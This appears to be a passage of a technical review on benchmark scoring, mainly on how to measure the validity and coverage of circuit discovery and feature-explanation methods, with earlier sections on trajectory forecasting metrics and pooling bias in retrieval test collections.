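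Another remedy is to score the whole forecast by the probability it gave to the path the car took. A forecast spread evenly over 20 metres then gets a low score, because it gives little probability to any one place. The 2025 review lists this approach among several alternatives. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) keeps the existing scores, but its model predicts a probability distribution and a separate step selects the $K$ guesses that should do best on a given score. The same forecast can therefore lead to different guesses for minFDE and for the miss rate, so a leaderboard partly measures skill at choosing guesses.

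### Relevant documents that nobody has judged

A search engine may cover millions of documents, too many for people to judge for every test query. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that people judged every document for every topic in the first test collections, but only because those collections were small. TREC, a long-running series of retrieval competitions, introduced pooling for larger collections. The organisers combine the top results from many systems and have people judge only those documents. For example, the pools for TREC's Deep Learning Track contained the top 10 results from each system, according to *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020).

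Benchmarks usually treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant. This is a reasonable approximation if the pool is deep and the systems that contributed to it are varied. An early analysis found that TREC's collections at the time were fair to systems that hadn't contributed. The approximation works less well for a new kind of system. If all the contributors matched keywords, the pool may leave out a relevant document that uses different words from the query, and a system that finds the document by its meaning loses points.

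*Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) found signs of this bias when it compared a neural system with an older keyword method. On several TREC collections, people had judged more of the keyword method's top results than of the neural system's. Ignoring the unjudged documents doesn't fix this, because the neural system is more likely to have found relevant ones among them and would get no credit for those.

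A benchmark can at least report what share of each system's results is unjudged. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes that a high share isn't necessarily a problem if it is about the same for all the systems being compared. A large difference between two systems is a much stronger warning.

The size of the bias varies a lot between datasets. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured it by leaving each of six families of systems out of the pool in turn. Documents that only the missing family had found then counted as irrelevant. This reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on one dataset, 8 on another, 1 on a third and none on a fourth. When a language model judged the new documents each time a system joined, all 19 reversals disappeared. But the study counted reversals relative to the full pool, so it couldn't detect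 relevant documents that all six families had missed.

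## Scoring how many of the valid explanations a method finds

A benchmark can score a set of explanations much as chemists score a set of conformers, with one number for how many of the returned answers are right and another for how many of the right answers the method returned. For explanations, these are validity and coverage. Let $A$ be the acceptable set and $G$ the set of explanations that a method returns, without duplicates. Then

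$$\text{validity} = \frac{|G \cap A|}{|G|}$$

Coverage also needs a rule for when two explanations count as the same. If $\text{dist}(x,g)$ is the distance between two explanations and $r$ is the largest distance at which they count as the same, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\,\Big|\{\, x \in A : \min_{g \in G \cap A} \text{dist}(x,g) \le r \,\}\Big|$$

Suppose that the acceptable set for the four-component network contains its two minimal sufficient sets, {a,c} and {b,c}, and that only exact matches count ($r = 0$).

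| Returned circuits | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| {a,c} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {a,c} and {b,c} | 1 | 1 |
| {a,c}, {b,c} and {a,d} | 2/3 | 1 |
| All 16 subsets | 1/8 | 1 |

A method can get full coverage by returning everything, so a coverage score means little without a validity score. Validity is also much easier to measure, because a benchmark can test each returned circuit by running the network. To calculate coverage, it has to know what else is in $A$.

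The choice of distance matters too. If distance is one minus overlap, the circuits {a,c} and {b,c} are 2/3 apart, but so are {a,c} and {a,d}, and {a,d} is invalid. The formula therefore gives no credit for an invalid circuit, however close it is to a valid one.

Research on explanations often uses "coverage" to mean something else, such as the set of inputs to which an explanation applies (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024, *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*). A circuit that works on every IOI prompt has full coverage in this sense, even if it is only one of many valid circuits. The term is common enough that *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the seven qualities it uses to classify metrics from 362 publications.

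No circuit discovery benchmark appears to report both validity and coverage as defined here. The closest work is on explaining classifiers' decisions, where algorithms can list every minimal explanation.

### How to list every minimal explanation

In this field, an explanation is usually a set of input features. A set is sufficient if its values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. For example, Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that outputs 1 if either of two features is 1. When both are 1, each feature alone is a minimal sufficient set, so the decision has two correct explanations.

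Researchers also look for minimal sets of features that can change the decision. The equivalent for a circuit is a minimal breaking set, a set of components whose removal breaks the output, with no unnecessary members. The four-component network has two of these, {c} and {a,b}.

A breaking set has to include at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every minimal breaking set, and vice versa. Each kind of set therefore determines the other, a relationship called hitting-set duality.

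Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use an algorithm that builds both lists at once. On the four-component network, it could run as follows:

1. Start with the empty set. It isn't sufficient, so removing all four components breaks the output. Shrink this removal to a minimal breaking set, such as {c}.
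2. Choose a minimal set that shares a member with {c}, which can only be {c} itself. It isn't sufficient, so removing a, b and d breaks the output. Shrink this removal to {a,b}.
3. Choose a minimal set that shares a member with both {c} and {a,b}, such as {a,c}. It is sufficient, so add it to the list.
4. Choose another such set that doesn't contain {a,c}. This gives {b,c}, which is also sufficient.
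5. Stop, because no candidates remain.

The search has shown that no other minimal sufficient set exists, so its coverage is known to be 1. Ordinary circuit discovery methods do not guarantee that they have found every such set.

However, the duality holds only if adding a component to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of the duality for circuits and also describe a small network without this property. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR:

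| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2$ |
| 2 and 3 | $x_1$ |
| 4 and 5 | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ |
| 6 | 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do 4 and 5, so the network outputs $x_2$. Component 1 alone gives the same output, which makes {1} a sufficient set. But removing component 2 from the full network breaks the output, because nothing cancels component 3 any more. The breaking set {2} therefore shares no member with the sufficient set {1}, and the duality fails.

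This network also has minimal sufficient sets of different sizes: {1}, {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}. A method that looks only for the smallest circuit finds only {1}, so its coverage is 1/5.

Language models probably aren't monotonic either. For example, adding a negative name mover to an IOI circuit that barely works could break it. Hadad and colleagues show that monotonicity holds under a stricter test, in which the circuit must match the network over a whole range of inputs, for every combination of replacement activations from a range at least as wide.

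Proving that a circuit meets standards like these takes a lot of computation. In Hadad and colleagues' tests on small image classifiers, circuits that passed on sampled inputs stayed accurate over the surrounding range in only 10% to 47% of cases. Circuits with a proof always stayed accurate and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. Hadad and colleagues use the duality to look for one smallest circuit, not to list the whole set.

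Canizales and colleagues try to list many explanations, each made of concepts such as "forest" and "harbour" instead of components. They erase concepts from a vision model's activations and look for minimal sets that preserve its classification. For satellite images of lakes that one model mistook for pasture, the duality search found an average of 195 such sets per image before it reached its limit. They then tested each explanation on the other images in the group, which raised the average to about 10,200. The first search therefore found at most about 2% of the minimal explanations, and nobody knows how many the second step missed.

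### Diversity is not coverage

A simpler option is to score how different the returned explanations are from one another, which doesn't require a reference set. Researchers often do this for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the decision. Someone refused a loan might learn that they would have got it with a higher income or with less debt. Two suggestions that differ by one dollar of income are hardly better than one, so a common diversity score is the average distance between pairs:

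$$\text{diversity} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{dist}(g_i, g_j)$$

where $k$ is the number of explanations.

Wrong answers can score higher on diversity than correct ones. In the four-component network, the wrong circuits {a,c} and {b,d} have a diversity of 1, while the two correct circuits have a diversity of only 2/3. Even when every answer is valid, diversity can fall as a method finds more of them. In the XOR network, {1} and {2,4} have a diversity of 1. Adding {2,5}, which is also valid, lowers diversity to 8/9 but raises coverage from 2/5 to 3/5. Diversity is useful for detecting near-duplicates, but a benchmark shouldn't use it to measure how much of the acceptable set a method has found.

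### Many models for one dataset

Related research studies the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one on a dataset. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) credits Fisher and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2018 and showing that a feature's importance varies substantially between models in the set. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the whole set for decision trees and for generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature. They can only sample the set for neural networks.

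Listing every good model of a dataset doesn't tell us how many explanations any one of those models has. Suppose one network works only through a and c, and another only through b and c. The circuit {a,c} is then right for the first network and wrong for the second. In the four-component network, {a,c} and {b,c} are both right.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, applies the Rashomon idea to explanations themselves. He starts with credit scores simulated from a known formula, in which credit utilisation matters slightly more than missed payments. Explanations of some accurate models reverse this order. He therefore has language models write a set of explanations that predict the data about equally well, and combines them. He proves that this procedure recovers the full set under certain conditions. But the set describes patterns in the data, not how a particular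 network works, and his experiments score predictions and explanation quality rather than coverage.

Some of the variety in these sets may also come from the explanation method. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 models for one dataset and 27 for the other. SHAP, a popular method for scoring features, gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons. If these differences were real, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, but this was not true in 66% to 76% of those cases. A benchmark that counts distinct explanations should run a similar test on each one before counting it.

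Reporting how importance varies across the set is one idea that could carry over from this research. In the four-component network, c is in every minimal sufficient set, a and b are each in half of them, and d is in none. These frequencies are compact, but they don't show whether a and b work together or replace each other.

### Finding out what is in the full set

A benchmark needs some idea of $A$ to measure coverage in a large model. Researchers could plant several routes in a network, but this is still only a proposal. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They fine-tune language models with small added adapters in which only a few units are active at each token. To plant a behaviour, they let examples of it update only a designated group of units, while the remaining data updates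 every unit.

They know that the behaviour's circuit should be inside the group, but not which units form it. They therefore score a discovered circuit by the share of its units that are in the group. The circuits their method found were mostly inside the group, far above chance. Two different circuits could both get full marks, which avoids the main problem with a single answer key. But without a list of the valid circuits inside the group, they can't measure coverage. They also note that the whole group can fail to produce the behaviour even when smaller parts of it succeed, because some units may suppress the behaviour. Monotonicity can therefore fail in these models too.

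Methods can also be tested on redundancy that researchers have already documented. Gong and colleagues did this by searching for the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. The AUROC for finding the backups was 0.94 when they first removed the right heads, but about 0.40 when they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage. The method therefore seems to find alternatives to a particular route, rather than heads that matter after any damage. This is a small test of coverage, because the method must be given one route and then find the other. The reference list may also be incomplete.

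For models without a documented alternative, a benchmark could pool circuits from many methods and runs, test each one, and use those that pass as a partial reference set. Chen and colleagues' overlap-penalised search could add circuits that ordinary reruns miss. Canizales and colleagues have already pooled explanations by sharing them between images, though they did so to find more explanations, not to score methods. A pool gives only an upper limit on coverage. If a method finds 30 of the 100 valid circuits in a pool, its true coverage is at most 30% and may be far lower.

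The overlap between searches could help estimate how many valid circuits they missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. Suppose two independent searches find 50 and 40 valid circuits, with 10 in common. The second search found 20% of the first search's circuits. If its 40 circuits are also 20% of all valid circuits, there are about 200 in total. Real searches probably favour the same easily found circuits, which would make this estimate too low. This method doesn't seem to have been tried on circuits.

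Failing to find another explanation is weak evidence that none exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* notes that the backup circuits it failed to find might appear only with a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges.

### Deciding which variants to count

Even a complete list can be misleading if it contains many versions of the same explanation. The small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had up to hundreds of thousands of explanations, some of which may differ only trivially. Suppose the acceptable set for the four-component network includes all six sufficient subsets. A method that returns {a,c} and {b,c} has a coverage of 1/3, and it can double this by also returning {a,c,d} and {b,c,d}. Counting only minimal sets prevents a method from raising its coverage this way.

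But minimal sets can also be redundant. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that outputs the value of its last feature. Suppose it has 21 yes-or-no features, and the last is "yes" exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. If all 21 are "yes", the last feature alone explains the decision, but so do any 10 of the others. This gives 184,757 minimal explanations. A method that returns only the most informative one would have almost zero coverage.

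Cooper and Amgoud solve this by discarding an explanation if another valid one applies to all the same inputs and more. Only the last feature then remains, and the method's coverage rises to 1. A similar rule for IOI could discard a circuit that works for one word order if another circuit works for both. The rule for circuits is a proposal. Cooper and Amgoud show that their own rule can make an explanation much harder to compute.

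A benchmark could also group circuits by how they respond to interventions, then count groups instead of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a version of this by testing whether edges from one circuit helped on another circuit's prompts. The smallest accuracy difference their test could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so circuits with smaller differences could end up in the same group. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that IOI circuits for individual prompts formed recurring families. But nobody seems to have used such groups to calculate coverage.

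The number of groups depends on which interventions the benchmark uses. Ablating a affects {a,c} and {b,c} differently, so a benchmark that includes this ablation puts them in separate groups. A benchmark that only swaps the names in the prompt puts them in the same group if a and b copy names in the same way. Including the ablation suits a user who wants to know which parts the network depends on, while using only name swaps suits one who wants to know what the network computes.

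*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a more general measure, called congruity, of whether two models use the same algorithm. It makes variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit. Congruity is high if a variant's activations resemble those of its own model no more often than those of the other model. The study tested this on six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between these and the two that count. A strict cut-off would therefore treat the sorting algorithms as different, while a looser one could treat them as the same. Congruity compares whole models, so researchers would have to adapt it to compare circuits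 within one model.

### One answer that describes the whole set

A method can return all the explanations in a single formula. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the complete reason for a classifier's decision as all its minimal sufficient sets joined by "or". For the four-component network, this is "(a and c) or (b and c)", which simplifies to "c and (a or b)". All correct versions of the formula are logically equivalent, and a scorer can recover each minimal sufficient set from any of them.

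*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) gives a medical example with the same structure. The complete reason for a patient's diagnosis is high blood pressure together with either a normal heart rate or a positive CT result. A high heart rate would have led to the same diagnosis, but the complete reason leaves this out because it uses only facts about this patient. "Complete" is therefore relative to the kinds of explanation the definition allows.

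A formula can be much shorter than the list of circuits it describes. If a model has ten necessary steps and two interchangeable heads for each, it has 1,024 minimal circuits, but a formula for them needs only 20 heads. A benchmark could expand the formula and score the circuits as usual. For example, "c and (a or d)" expands to {a,c} and {c,d}, which gives a validity of 1/2 and a coverage of 1/2. If a formula expands to too many circuits to test, the benchmark could estimate validity from a random sample of them.

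The formula also gives the minimal breaking sets, which *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) calls necessary reasons. For a broad class of formulas, the paper shows how to list the shortest necessary reasons efficiently, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard. In a benchmark, checking what a formula implies about breaking the network might therefore be easier than finding the smallest circuit.

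These methods start from a classifier that researchers can write as a logical formula, whereas the formula for a language model has to come from experiments. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses two searches to derive one for GPT-2 small. The noising search starts with the intact model and corrupts edges, while the denoising search starts with a corrupted run and restores them. The paper labels edges AND if only the noising search finds them, OR if only the denoising search does, and ADDER if both do, meaning that their effects add up.

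On IOI, the inputs to each OR gate almost always had the same function, as expected if they are interchangeable. Circuits also varied less between random seeds when the method combined the two searches. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two runs differed on about 90 fewer edges on average with Edge Pruning and about 22 fewer with ACDC. However, these circuits were no more faithful than ordinary ones.

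The labels can also be wrong when one gate feeds into another, because the rule assumes that each gate connects directly to the output. In the four-component network, the OR gate feeds into an AND gate. A noising search might return {a,c}, and a denoising search that restores c first would return {a,b}. The rule then correctly labels c as AND, but labels b as OR and a as ADDER, even though a and b do the same job.

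In this example, the noising search has found one minimal sufficient set and the denoising search has found one minimal breaking set. Continuing until both lists are complete, as the duality algorithm does, would give the correct formula, "c and (a or b)". A complete search could be practical for a small planted network or for a few groups of heads in a language model, provided that adding components doesn't break working circuits.
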